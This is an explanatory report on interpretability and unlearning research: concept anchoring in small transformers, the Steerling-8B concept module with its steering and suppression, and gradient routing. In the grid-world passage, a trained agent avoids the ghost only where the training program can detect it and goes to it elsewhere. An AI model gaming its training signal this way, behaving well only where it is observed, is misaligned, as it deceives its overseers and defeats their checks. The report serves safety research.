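Unlike the colour autoencoder, a transformer has no single layer where an anchor would be enough. The interpretability survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) explains that each layer adds to the residual stream twice, first through an attention block and then through a feed-forward block. The attention block draws on the states (the residual-stream vectors) at other positions, so information about one word can spread to the states of later words. A five-token line in a four-layer model has 25 states, counting the embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer). Anchoring red to a chosen direction therefore requires deciding which of the 25 states to pull toward it.

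The decision is harder with text because a realistic label, such as "this paragraph is about protein synthesis", covers a whole passage, and many of the words in it have nothing to do with proteins. In the autoencoder, each label belonged to one colour and therefore to one latent vector. When Fraser first suggested extending the method to transformers, in reply to a reader's question, he proposed labelling individual tokens. In the 2026 experiments, only whole sequences had labels, which made the problem harder.

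### The colour-mixing model

Fraser trained small transformers to complete equations such as "red + blue = purple", where the answer lies midway between the two colours. The 216 colours combine six levels each of red, green and blue. Each colour is a single token, and the model never receives its channel values. Fraser chose 216 colours because a grid of 27 was too coarse to express the mixtures, according to progress reports posted with the funding proposal *concept control in transformers with sparse concept anchoring*. Models trained on the smaller grid could not answer equations that were not in their training data. With 216 colours, models answered such equations almost perfectly.

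The network has 64-dimensional states and is a simplified form of the normalised transformer, which Loshchilov and colleagues introduced in *nGPT* (2024). An ordinary transformer adds each block's output to the state. A normalised one moves the state part of the way towards the output and then rescales it to length 1:

h ← Norm(h + α(h_block − h))

Here h_block is the block's output, also of length 1, and α is a learned step size for each dimension. Every state therefore lies on a unit sphere, as in the autoencoder, and the anchor penalty 1 − h · v works at every layer without modification. Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026), in *Training nGPT*, scaled the architecture to language models with up to 30 billion parameters. The largest needed about half as many training tokens as an unnormalised counterpart to reach the same loss. Most published language models are unnormalised, however, so anchoring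 a concept in one would mean adapting the penalty.

Before anchoring anything, Fraser examined what the model learns unaided. Fraser trained a linear probe (a simple formula fitted to read a quantity from the activations) to recover the three channels from the embeddings of all the colours but one, then applied it to the colour left out. Repeating this for every colour produced a recognisable colour cube. The model had inferred the geometry of colour only from which tokens combine to give which. But nobody chose the directions the cube lies in, and all the colours are nearly at right angles to each of the 64 axes, which leaves the first axis almost free for red.

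Another experiment without an anchor is more troubling for the method. Fraser trained a model on colour names and on hexadecimal codes such as "#f00", without ever combining the two in one equation. The model learned both tasks well, but it represented each name as a single concept and each code one channel at a time. When Fraser added equations that combined names with codes, the model could solve them, but the representations stayed separate. An anchor trained on labelled names might therefore not move the representations of the codes for red. Language has many such cases. The same dangerous procedure can appear in English, in Chinese or as a chemical formula, so labels would probably have to cover each form.

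### Pulling red in and keeping other colours out

The anchored experiments use two of the autoencoder's penalties, the anchor term and the anti-subspace term, both applied to the first axis. Labels are again sparse and noisy. When the autoencoder's labelling formula is applied to the first colour in each equation, about 0.12 per cent of all lines get a label, and pure red still gets one 8 per cent of the time. Pure red accounts for 31 per cent of the labelled lines, and the ten reddest colours account for 85 per cent.

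With the anchor term alone, red moved to the chosen direction, but the other colours moved towards it too. This can happen because a token has the same embedding wherever it appears. Pulling every position of a labelled "red + blue" towards the anchor therefore also moves blue in "blue + green", and the anchor term doesn't push it back.

The anti-subspace term pushes every state out of the subspace, labelled or not. The label frequencies suggest why this can remove blue without also removing red. A line that begins with pure red has an 8 per cent chance of a label, while a line with blue in second place has a chance of about 0.12 per cent, which comes entirely from the first colour. Relative to the push, the pull from the labels is therefore much stronger on red than on blue, so some range of settings should keep red in the subspace and remove blue. In the experiments, adding the term restored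 the separation between red and the other colours.

Fraser also tried applying the anchor term only to the first colour in each equation. This limited the drift more than repulsion did, and combining the two worked somewhat better still. But applying the term this way requires knowing where the concept is in the sequence, which a developer labelling ordinary text would not know.

The strength of the repulsion matters less than its timing. Keeping it high for longer contained the drift without bringing red closer to the other colours. With a constant repulsion of the same total strength, alignment no longer fell gradually from red through orange to colours with no red in them. The anchor term needed no schedule, and training could be half as long. The recipe is therefore simpler than the hand-tuned one for the autoencoder, but it still requires finding a schedule for the repulsion.

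### Choosing which states to pull

In the first version, the anchor term was a plain average over all the states in a labelled equation, so training aligned all of them with the anchor. When the first colour was red, for example, the states at "+", the second colour and "=" all aligned with red's direction, though the model still gave correct answers. It is debatable whether this is a fault. The label means "there is something red in this equation", and a direction that is active throughout such equations represents that fairly well. It might be useful for switching off a whole topic. But an edit along that direction would be imprecise, because it would disturb every state in the equation, including those that carry the other colour.

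Fraser's remedy was to replace the average with mellowmax, a function that Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed as a smooth substitute for taking a maximum. For n numbers x₁ to xₙ it is

mm(x) = (1/ω) log[(1/n) Σ exp(ωxᵢ)]

The setting ω controls its behaviour. Large positive values give nearly the maximum, values near zero give the ordinary average, and large negative values give nearly the minimum. Anchoring uses a negative ω, since the x's are distances from the anchor and the aim is to concentrate on the closest state. The derivative of mellowmax with respect to xᵢ gives the share of the pull that position i receives:

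exp(ωxᵢ) / Σ exp(ωxⱼ)

Suppose that, partway through training, the states for "red", "+" and "blue" are at distances of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0 from the anchor, an average of 0.8. With ω = −5, the three exponentials are 0.0821, 0.0111 and 0.0067, and mellowmax is 0.68. The pull then divides among the three states as follows (the values of ω are illustrative).

| Position | Distance | Share with plain average | Share with ω = −5 | Share with ω = −20 |
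|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.5 | 33% | 82% | over 99.9% |
| + | 0.9 | 33% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| blue | 1.0 | 33% | 7% | under 0.1% |

The process reinforces itself, because the position nearest the anchor gets the strongest pull and moves nearer still. But one position must first gain a lead, because before training every state is at a distance of about 1 and mellowmax hardly differs from an average. Red probably gains this lead because all labelled lines contain it, while the colour beside it varies and "+" appears in every line. A very sharp setting could concentrate the pull on the wrong position before that lead has formed. This may be why only the softest setting Fraser tried kept the grading intact in every run.

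With pooling, most of the alignment was at the first colour when that colour was red, and colours containing no red were about as unaligned as in the unanchored model. Fraser then let either colour in an equation trigger the label. In each equation, the pull went to the red colour, and red stood out from the other colours as clearly as in a version trained with the position to anchor specified. This is the most encouraging result because it removes the need for token labels, at least in sequences this short.

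Results could differ for longer passages. Suppose a passage has 150 tokens, with the relevant token's state at a distance of 0.5 and the other 149 at 1.0. With ω = −5, the relevant token receives only about 8 per cent of the pull. Raising that to 80 per cent would require an ω of about −13, but sharper settings sometimes lost the grading. A longer passage may also contain several relevant words, so a function that favours a single token may not be the right choice.

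Passages of about this length are what Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, had to work with when they trained a model of 8 billion parameters on concept labels for chunks of text. Their model estimates, for each token, the probability kₜ that a concept is present, and the training loss compares the label with the probability that it is present at least once:

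1 − Π(1 − kₜ)

For a labelled chunk, this splits the gradient among the tokens' raw scores in proportion to kₜ, so it also favours the most likely tokens, though less sharply than mellowmax can. It has no ω to tune, but it needs a probability at each token, which their architecture provides and a bare direction in the residual stream does not.

### Cost to the model, and the missing interventions

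In every anchored condition, the share of equations answered exactly right stayed within 0.02 of the unanchored baseline. Fraser also looked for the point where anchoring begins to harm accuracy and reports that the main experiments stay well below it. Probes could still read the colour cube from the anchored models about as well as from the baseline, though that comparison is noisy. Fraser preregistered the method and hypotheses of all six anchored experiments and reports that several hypotheses failed. This makes the positive results more credible than those of a single experiment picked afterwards.

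The anchored experiments used one token per colour, which makes the task easier for anchoring. Fraser had earlier written that a language with one token per concept isn't a good test of a transformer, because the geometry is available in the embeddings before any layer runs, and had instead trained models in which each colour was a random string of letters. Virology has no single token, so a model has to infer from many words that a passage is about it. Pooling might still find the right states, but they would be in later layers, and Fraser is unsure where to apply the pull in those layers, even in the colour task.

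The larger gap is that Fraser has not yet tried to use the anchored axis to control the model. The experiments show that red can be put on a chosen axis of a transformer, but they don't include suppressing or ablating it, anchoring a second concept beside it, or comparing the method with gradient routing or sparse autoencoders. Fraser expects that removing red will reduce accuracy to near chance on equations that contain red, without affecting the others. That depends on whether the model uses the anchored direction to compute its answers, which a probe can't determine because the model might carry the same information elsewhere.

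*Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations* (Ye and Cui, 2026) provides the closest evidence from a real language model. Ye and Cui took a trained model with 3.8 billion parameters and reserved 16 of its 3,072 residual-stream dimensions as flags for five concepts: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. Fine-tuning first supplied the correct flags at every layer, then penalised the model for failing to produce them itself. Afterwards, overwriting the flags changed what the model wrote. When asked for a funny story with "animals" forced on and "dogs" forced off, it wrote about an owl and a squirrel. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose only slightly, from 11.04 to 11.16. Reserving 128 dimensions raised it to 12.22.

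A model can therefore come to rely on reserved dimensions in the residual stream, although Ye and Cui support this with sample completions rather than a measured success rate. Deleting those dimensions may not remove the concepts, however. Probes restricted to the other 3,056 dimensions still detected the five concepts with an average accuracy of 71.9 per cent, compared with 82.3 per cent for the original model with all its dimensions. For programming, accuracy was still 93.2 per cent. Ye and Cui also used far more labelling than Fraser, with known concepts for each of 50,000 synthetic texts. Because they started from a finished model, their result weakens the case that such structure must be present from the start of training.

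Fraser's next stage is to anchor an operation, such as addition, and to attempt the first interventions. As of 19 November 2026, the project page had no results from this stage. Fraser may already have a solution to one problem left over from the autoencoder, the large differences between training runs when red was deleted. When Fraser repeated the deletion, those differences disappeared if the deleted concept had a specified replacement to map to. A later experiment will have the model classify completed equations as true or false. If suppression can stop the model from completing red equations while it still recognises correct ones, developers might be able to remove a model's ability to produce a harmful behaviour but keep its ability to detect it.

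After that, Fraser plans to train a small language model with anchors for sentiment, formality and refusal, and then to add anchors to an existing open-weight model. Sycophancy is the leading candidate for a safety-relevant target in that model. Jesse Hoogland, who runs the research organisation Timaeus, once employed Fraser and recommended the project to a funder. Hoogland sees a risk of staying too long with toy systems and then moving to large models too soon, and would rather see simple interventions work in small language models before anyone tries to anchor something as abstract as deception.

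## Steerling-8B: passing predictions through named concepts

Guide Labs has built tens of thousands of named concepts into an 8-billion-parameter language model, using an architectural method that began in image classification. Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020 for tasks such as grading arthritis from a knee X-ray. One part of their network estimates features such as bone spurs, and another computes the grade from those estimates alone. A doctor who disagrees with an estimate can correct it and see how the grade changes. Chen and colleagues introduced concept whitening the same year. It removes the correlations between a layer's axes, then rotates the axes to match the concepts.

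Steerling-8B, the Guide Labs model that Madsen and colleagues trained on labelled chunks of text, is much larger than earlier models of this kind and has far more concepts. Guide Labs sells this approach and in June 2026 introduced Clarity, a platform built on it. The company's own staff produced most of the published evidence about Steerling-8B.

### Building the concept library

Madsen and colleagues found no existing list of concepts broad enough, so they generated one from the training text. They cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of about 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code. A language model, Mistral Small, wrote 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk, producing 14 million distinct tags. The researchers grouped these by meaning into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 that failed a coherence test. Mistral named and described the rest, and merging near-duplicates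 left about 33,600 concepts. Short lists of labels for tone, demographic references and alignment brought the total to 33,732, of which only eight concern alignment. A smaller model then learned to assign the labels and annotated all 11 billion chunks of the training corpus.

The concepts' names are better than the automatic labels that mark which concepts appear in a text. In a blind test on 34 concepts, eight people rated how well different names fitted the words most typical of each concept. Mistral's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and 2.72 for names borrowed from similar concepts. But when Mistral rated the relevance of the automatic labels on new text, they averaged only 2.94 on a five-point scale where 2 means a weak or tangential connection.

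Labels are also missing wherever the annotating model overlooked a concept. The training loss treats a missing label as evidence that the concept is absent, so it lowers the concept's activation on those passages. If a passage about virology lacks the virology label, some other part of the representation has to encode the topic. Fraser's anchor term is less sensitive to missing labels, because an unlabelled example has no effect on it.

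### Rebuilding the hidden state

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, so it fills in masked tokens, in blocks of 64, instead of always predicting the next token. The concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the output layer, and it works with either kind of model.

At each position, the last of the 32 layers produces a vector h of 4,096 numbers. A small network takes h and estimates the probability kᵢ that each of the 33,732 supervised concepts is present. Every concept also has a learned vector Kᵢ. The module multiplies each vector by its probability and adds up the results to get k̂. Another small network does the same for 101,196 discovered concepts, which have no labels and acquire their meaning during training. Their sum is û. In the finished model, only the 32 strongest supervised concepts and the 128 strongest discovered ones count at each position. Whatever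 they fail to reproduce is the residual:

ε = h − k̂ − û

The output layer then receives all three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses. The language-modelling loss scores the predictions made from h̄, and the concept loss compares the concept probabilities with the chunk labels. A reconstruction loss measures the squared distance between û and what remains of h after subtracting the vectors of the labelled concepts, so that the discovered concepts learn what the labels leave out. An independence loss penalises correlation between k̂ and û, which discourages the discovered concepts from duplicating the supervised ones. Training also zeroes parts of the residual at random, which makes the model depend on it less.

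These losses don't guarantee that a concept carries only what its name describes. In 2021, Mahinpei and colleagues called this problem concept leakage. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a concept named "sports" might also carry information about gender. Leakage can happen because an activation may take any value between 0 and 1, and the language-modelling loss favours any use of those values that improves prediction.

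Koh and colleagues dealt with leakage by training the two parts of their network separately and giving the second part the correct concept labels. A language model has no correct labels when people use it, so Madsen and colleagues phased them out during training. At first the output layer always received the correct labels, later it received them half the time, and by the end it received only predicted ones.

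The timing mattered. In a trial with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the correct labels entirely during pretraining left language performance unchanged, but the match between each concept's name and the tokens it promotes stalled at about 2.6 out of 5, instead of reaching 3.7. Even a good match doesn't rule out leakage, because a concept can promote all the right words and still carry other information.

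### Splitting a token's score among concepts

The output layer has a vector W for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product h̄·W, and the model converts the scores of all tokens into probabilities. Since h̄ is a sum, the score is a sum too:

score = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ·W) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ·W) + ε·W

Here uⱼ and Uⱼ are the activation and vector of a discovered concept. Suppose, in two dimensions, that h = (1, 1.2) and that the token "virus" has the vector W = (2, 1). With two supervised concepts and one discovered concept, the split might look like this:

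| Part | Activation | Vector | Vector · W | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Infectious disease" (supervised) | 0.8 | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| "Gardening" (supervised) | 0.1 | (−1, 1) | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Discovered concept | 0.5 | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Residual | n/a | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total | | | | 3.2 |

The contributions add up to the full score, h·W = 2 + 1.2 = 3.2. Switching off "infectious disease" and leaving the rest unchanged lowers the score to exactly 1.2. The effect on the probability of "virus" also depends on how much the same edit lowers the scores of other tokens.

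The split is exact only because of the residual. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described the first published version of the module, in which the output layer received only k̂ + û. It reported that models with this module performed almost as well as ordinary ones. Madsen and colleagues later kept the residual after finding that a 1.5-billion-parameter model performed much worse without it. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense where guessing gives 25 per cent, the model levelled off at about 31 per cent without the residual and reached 36 per cent with it.

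With the residual, the module is no longer a true bottleneck. The residual ε is defined as whatever the concepts leave over, so the three parts always add up to h. The step-by-step diagram in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) shows the model removing the concept information from the vector and then adding it back. Unless somebody edits a concept, the finished model's output layer receives the same vector as it would without the module. A library of random vectors would give an equally exact split, though probably with a much larger residual. Whether the split is informative therefore depends on how much of the score goes through the concepts and on whether their names are accurate.

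### How much goes through the concepts, and at what cost

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) puts the concept module's share of each prediction at over 84 per cent on held-out text, and Madsen and colleagues give 87.6 per cent. They take the absolute values of the total contributions from the supervised concepts, the discovered concepts and the residual, then divide the sum of the first two by the sum of all three. In the example, this gives (1.9 + 0.5)/3.2, or 75 per cent, with the supervised concepts contributing 59 percentage points. The published share also combines both kinds of concept, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction goes through concepts the developers named in advance.

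Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes discovered concepts with recognizable meanings, including one for British spelling, one for "you" in six languages and one for broken Unicode characters. Discovered concepts score lower than supervised ones on a measure of coherence, mostly 0.20 to 0.30 compared with 0.35 to 0.45. Someone also has to work out afterwards what each one represents, which fixing concepts in advance was supposed to avoid.

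Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from the finished model has only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is good evidence that the concepts carry most of the information those tasks require, but it doesn't show that the residual contains no information about any particular topic.

Madsen and colleagues say that Steerling-8B scores within about 10 per cent of comparable models on average, although those models used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Much of its relative strength comes from two mathematics tests, which the last column of the table excludes.

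| Model | Compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average of seven tests | Average without mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 61.8 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 64.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 71.1 |

With mathematics excluded, Steerling-8B comes last, narrowly behind LLaMA2 and DeepSeek. The models also differ in their training data and methods, so this comparison is weak evidence of how much the concept module hurts performance. Madsen and colleagues therefore trained smaller models with and without the module. It raised the loss by a small amount that did not grow with compute. They did not train an 8-billion-parameter model without the module, so its effect at that size is extrapolated from the smaller models.

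### Steering and suppression

Researchers steer the model towards a concept by adding the concept's vector to the hidden state at masked positions, in every layer from a chosen one onward. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) tests 100 concepts on 20 prompts each, using a Mistral model to score the results from 0 to 2. Steering raised the average score for expressing the concept from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the score for text quality from 1.633 to 1.371.

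Madsen and colleagues compared steering with simply putting the concept's name and description in the prompt. On 72 concepts, the model as it stood after pretraining scored as follows:

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined (harmonic mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |

Giving a concept a known direction was not enough to make that direction a reliable control. Steering expressed the concept more strongly but damaged the text, and about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered. They attribute this to the model never having encountered an injected vector during training.

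To fix this, they added steering to a final stage of training on 150 billion tokens. In four short phases, they injected concept vectors and trained the model to activate the matching concept and favour words that express it. In a shorter trial, this raised the combined score from 1.088 to 1.189 with almost no change on other benchmarks. The finished model scored 1.148, about the same as prompting had achieved before the final stage. Mistral Small, which had named the concepts, also judged whether the text expressed them.

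Suppression uses the same vectors in reverse. The researchers push the hidden state away from the concept and lower the score of each token that aligns positively with the concept's vector, in proportion to that alignment. When they tried plain subtraction on a publishing concept, it suppressed "ISBN" and "Penguin" but promoted unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoint". Fraser's code avoids the same side effect in the colour autoencoder by leaving cyan alone when it suppresses red.

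There is less evidence for suppression than for steering. Nguyen illustrates it with one prompt, about a landlord who won't return a deposit. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports a larger test on prompts from WildGuard, a dataset that includes harmful requests about weapons, self-harm and manipulation. Concept control reduced the share of harmful responses from 80 to 29 per cent. The company says this is better than fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, but the fine-tuning result comes from a different model, LLaMA-8B.

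Besides suppressing concepts, the intervention copied in the activations that accompany the sentence "I cannot help with that", which can produce a refusal regardless of what the model has learned. The company gives no figure for how often the same intervention makes the model refuse harmless requests, and acknowledges that it has only begun to stress-test the method.

*Interpretability without actionability* (2026), an outside evaluation, set concept activations in Steerling-8B to chosen values and tested other techniques on another model, Qwen 2.5 7B. According to its subtitle, such methods "cannot correct language model errors" even when the internal representations are nearly perfect. The paper's account of Steerling-8B calls for some caution because it describes all 33,732 concepts as medical, although medicine makes up only 8 per cent of the library.

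### Does disentanglement grow with scale?

Madsen and colleagues claim that interpretability improves over three orders of magnitude of compute. One of their four measures is disentanglement, for which they use the independence loss. This loss measures how far each coordinate of k̂ rises and falls with each coordinate of û across many tokens, then combines the squares of those measurements. A value of zero means that the supervised part and the discovered part have no linear relationship.

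This is a narrow definition of disentanglement. The measure doesn't test whether two supervised concepts, such as vaccines and biological weapons, are separate from each other. It also misses nonlinear relationships and leaves out the residual. Halving every number in û would cut the measure to a quarter of its value without separating anything.

The range of compute is narrower than the claim suggests. The smaller models with a concept module used between 10¹⁹ and about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a 31-fold range. The range exceeds three orders of magnitude only when Steerling-8B, which used 7.6 × 10²², is included. Among the smaller models, the measure fell as compute increased, but the trend was clear only after the final phase of training, in which the learning rate drops to zero and the model starts to use only its strongest concepts. Before that phase, compute explained 14 per cent of the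 variation in the measure.

Steerling-8B ended with a value of 1.55, better than the 2.19 extrapolated from the smaller models. The value had risen sharply in the last third of pretraining, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to heavier masking and the phasing out of correct labels. They then changed the masking schedule and added a penalty on correlation between the supervised concepts and the residual, and the value fell from 1.91 to 1.55. Scale alone did not produce this improvement, and nothing in the small trials had indicated the problem.

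### What remains after suppression

An exact split describes only the last, linear step of the computation. The 32 layers that produce h are as opaque as in any other transformer. When Madsen and colleagues asked the model whether to put all one's savings into one stock, the largest contributions to part of its answer came from "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets", with "Small Number Representations" and "Second-Person Address" also in the top five. These names describe the subject and style of the answer, but not how the model arrived at its advice to diversify. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and do not claim that people can understand the whole model. A commenter in the forum thread *Steerling-8B* objects that training activations to match labels could make the model only look interpretable.

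Suppressed content can also reach the output by other routes. In the worked example, "virus" still gets a score of 1.2 from the discovered concept and the residual after "infectious disease" is suppressed. Overlapping supervised concepts that remain in the library could also contribute. If a program recalculated the residual after the edit, the residual would include the removed contribution and restore the original score of 3.2.

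The 33,732 vectors for known concepts have to overlap because they share only 4,096 dimensions, although Madsen and colleagues say that the module avoids superposition by giving every concept its own vector. The 101,196 discovered concepts are even more crowded because, to save memory, the researchers built their vectors from combinations of only 256 directions. Editing one concept will therefore often disturb others, though the developer can calculate the overlaps from the vectors.

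One could check for leftover content directly by training a classifier to detect a suppressed concept in û and ε. Ismail and colleagues ran a related test on their earlier design and found that, at every model size, classifiers detected concepts better from the supervised part than from the remainder. This comparison does not show how much concept information the remainder still contains.

Nguyen calls suppression "unlearning at inference time", but it changes no weights, and Guide Labs has released Steerling-8B's weights publicly, so anyone can run the model without suppression. Neither Madsen and colleagues nor the company's posts report a relearning test. To run a meaningful one, developers would first have to delete what the 32 layers have learned about a topic, and the concept module gives them no way to do that. Text on every topic can update the weights in all of those layers during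 training, so the knowledge behind a concept has no assigned place in them, even though the concept has a known vector at the output.

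## Gradient routing and selective gradient masking

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for assigning a body of knowledge to chosen weights, which Steerling-8B's concept module cannot do. A developer reserves some neurons for a topic, arranges for text on that topic to train mainly those neurons, and deletes them after training. At each training step, the method changes only the backward pass, which calculates how to update each weight, and leaves the network's predictions the same.

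### Masking the gradient

The backward pass starts at the loss L and moves back through the network one component at a time. If component v feeds into several later components u, the derivative of the loss with respect to v is a sum with one term for each u. Gradient routing multiplies every term by a mask weight α, which can differ from one training example to the next:

∂L/∂v = Σ α · (∂L/∂u) · (∂u/∂v), summed over every u that v feeds into

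When every α is 1, this is ordinary training. An α of 0 blocks a term, and a negative α reverses it, so the component moves away from the right answer. Cloud and colleagues mask the outputs of a few layers, so they don't have to set a mask for every connection. They usually use one mask for forget data and another for retain data, which adds almost no computation to a training step.

The code takes one line. If a is a neuron's activation and m is its mask, the program passes on

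m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The two terms always add up to a, so the forward pass stays the same, while the gradient shrinks by a factor of m.

In a simple example, a layer has two neurons, one for general use and one reserved for forget data. The input is 1, the incoming weights are 0.4 and 0.2, and both outgoing weights are 1, so the output is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The correct output is 1, the loss is half the squared error, and each update moves a weight by half its gradient.

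On a retain example, both masks are 1 and every weight is updated. The incoming weights rise to 0.6 and 0.4, and the outgoing weights to 1.08 and 1.04. If the developer now deletes the reserved neuron, the output is 0.6 × 1.08 = 0.65, so part of what the layer learned from the retain example is lost too.

On a forget example, the general neuron's mask is 0, so its incoming weight stays at 0.4, while the reserved neuron learns as before. But the general neuron's outgoing weight still rises to 1.08, because that weight comes after the masked activation and its gradient doesn't pass through the mask. Deleting the reserved neuron leaves an output of 0.43, up from 0.40 before the update. The part of the model that the developer keeps has therefore learned a little from the forget example.

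### Splitting a representation

The first experiment used an autoencoder like Fraser's, but with handwritten digits instead of colours. Its encoder turned each image into 32 numbers. Cloud and colleagues let the digits 0 to 4 train only the first half of this encoding and the digits 5 to 9 only the second. To check whether the second half held any information about the digits 0 to 4, they trained a separate decoder, which they call a certificate, to reconstruct all ten digits from that half alone. Its average error per pixel was 0.08 for 5 to 9 and 0.32 for 0 to 4, for which it produced nearly the same image every time. This is a stronger test than reading one direction, because the certificate could use any pattern in the 16 numbers.

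The split depended on both the masks and the training penalties, including a heavy one on the sum of the encoding's absolute values, which discourages the encoder from using numbers it does not need. Training with the penalties but no masks gave a certificate error of 0.13 for both groups of digits, and training with the masks but no penalties also produced no split. Cloud and colleagues call the separation "unnatural" for this task because all digits consist of similar strokes.

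In one control run, an autoencoder trained only on the digits 5 to 9, without masks or penalties, produced encodings from which a certificate could reconstruct the digits 0 to 4 as accurately as the digits 5 to 9. The features learned from the permitted data were enough to represent the data left out. Data filtering can fail in the same way on text if the unwanted ability consists mostly of skills the model also learns from the permitted text.

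Masking the gradient for a single token in a language model also affected many other tokens. Cloud and colleagues trained a 20-layer model with 303 million parameters on educational web pages. Wherever the next token was "California", they blocked the gradient in every dimension of the residual stream except one, from layer 6 to layer 18. They then ranked the vocabulary by how closely each token's output vector aligned with that dimension. Variants of "California" came first, followed by Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida, Arizona and Sacramento, none of which they had routed. The top 300 included "almonds" and "Schwarzenegger", but also "timeout" and "villain".

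Adding a constant to that dimension while the model ran made it write about California. Four of the five samples in the paper mention the state, often ungrammatically, and the fifth is about the nervous system. The dimension resembles an anchor, but it came from masks on one token, without an anchoring penalty. In any language model, words used in similar contexts tend to have similar output vectors, which is probably part of why the other place names became associated with the dimension too.

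### Deleting the reserved part

Cloud and colleagues developed a procedure for removing knowledge, called "expand, route, ablate". They first tried it on a 28-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. The forget data were all the stories that mentioned a tree, forest or woodland, about 20 per cent of the total.

- **Expand:** They added 64 neurons to each of the first five layers.
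- **Route:** They trained the model from scratch, with masks that depended on how typical each token was of the forget stories. "Tree" got the full mask, "bird" a partial one and "room" none. The full mask multiplied the original neurons' gradient by −0.75, so those neurons learned to make the word less likely.
- **Ablate:** They deleted the added neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on 64 retain stories to repair the damage.

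They then hid some of the labels and treated the unlabelled forget stories as retain data. This should not favour any method, since all of them lose the same labels. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* (2025), a forum post arguing for gradient routing, gives approximate figures taken from the paper's plot. With half the forget stories labelled, routing raised the loss on forget stories by about 0.5 and filtering raised it by about 0.3. With a quarter labelled, the increases were about 0.25 and 0.15. The ordinary model's loss on these stories was 1.47.

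Some of that advantage may come from general damage, since anything that makes the model worse at writing stories also raises its loss on stories about trees. Asked to continue a story unrelated to trees, the edited model wrote that a girl "saw a sad boy sitting bald man sitting heart empty". The loss on retain stories rose in proportion to the amount of data routed. A control model that had neurons added and deleted but no routing hardly changed, so the damage came from the routing.

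When every forget story had a label, filtering best resisted relearning from 64 forget stories. RMU, the post-hoc method that scrambles activations, initially raised the forget loss the most, but relearning undid most of the increase. After correcting for general damage, Cloud and colleagues found that routing resisted relearning about as well as RMU. Applying RMU to the routed model worked better than either method alone.

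The researchers repeated the procedure on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, this time routing only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons initially raised the loss more on general text (by 1.94) than on virology text (by 1.69). They then fine-tuned the model on about 4 million tokens of general text, followed by 20 steps on two virology documents. After this, the loss was still 0.032 higher than before the deletion on general text and 0.182 higher on virology text. This means that the probability the model assigned to the correct token was about 3 per cent lower than before on general text and 17 per cent lower on virology text.

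The increase on virology text was nearly as large, at 0.171, when the researchers left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation, so the model had not just learned to avoid those words. But an attack with two documents is very weak compared with the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models. A commenter on the forum post judged gradient routing with partial labels to be well behind that work.

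The last experiment removed a behaviour from an agent that moved around a five-by-five grid containing a diamond and a ghost. The goal was to train the agent to reach the diamond and avoid the ghost. On most squares, the training program could detect that the agent had reached one of the two, but not which one. The agent could see on which squares the program could tell them apart, so it could learn to behave well only there. When training simply punished identified visits to the ghost, the agent learned to avoid the ghost on those squares but to go to it elsewhere whenever it was closer than the diamond.

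Cloud and colleagues instead rewarded the agent for reaching either object and gave it two modules, one for each object. When the program could identify the object, only that object's module learned from the episode; otherwise both did. After training, they switched off the ghost module. The remaining agent headed for the diamond, and it outperformed the other methods even when the program could identify only 1 per cent of the objects. With 5 per cent identified, it did about as well as the other methods did with 30 per cent. It still walked into the ghost when the ghost was on the shortest path to the diamond.

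The grid experiment depended on the agent still behaving coherently without one of its modules, which a larger system might not do. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has since applied gradient routing to reinforcement learning on language models with up to 8 billion parameters.

### Masking weights instead of activations

In December 2025, a team including Alex Cloud and Jacob Goldman-Wetzler published a revised method, selective gradient masking. It corrects the two faults in the two-neuron example, where a forget example changed one of the general neuron's weights and a retain example trained the reserved neuron.

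The revised method masks the gradients of the weights themselves. On forget data, the backward pass runs normally through the whole network, but the training program discards the updates to every weight outside the reserved part. In the example, the general neuron's outgoing weight now stays at 1. Earlier layers also get an accurate gradient. The gradient reaching the layer below has its full size of 0.24, whereas the 2024 masks reduced it to 0.08 by blocking the flow back through the general neuron.

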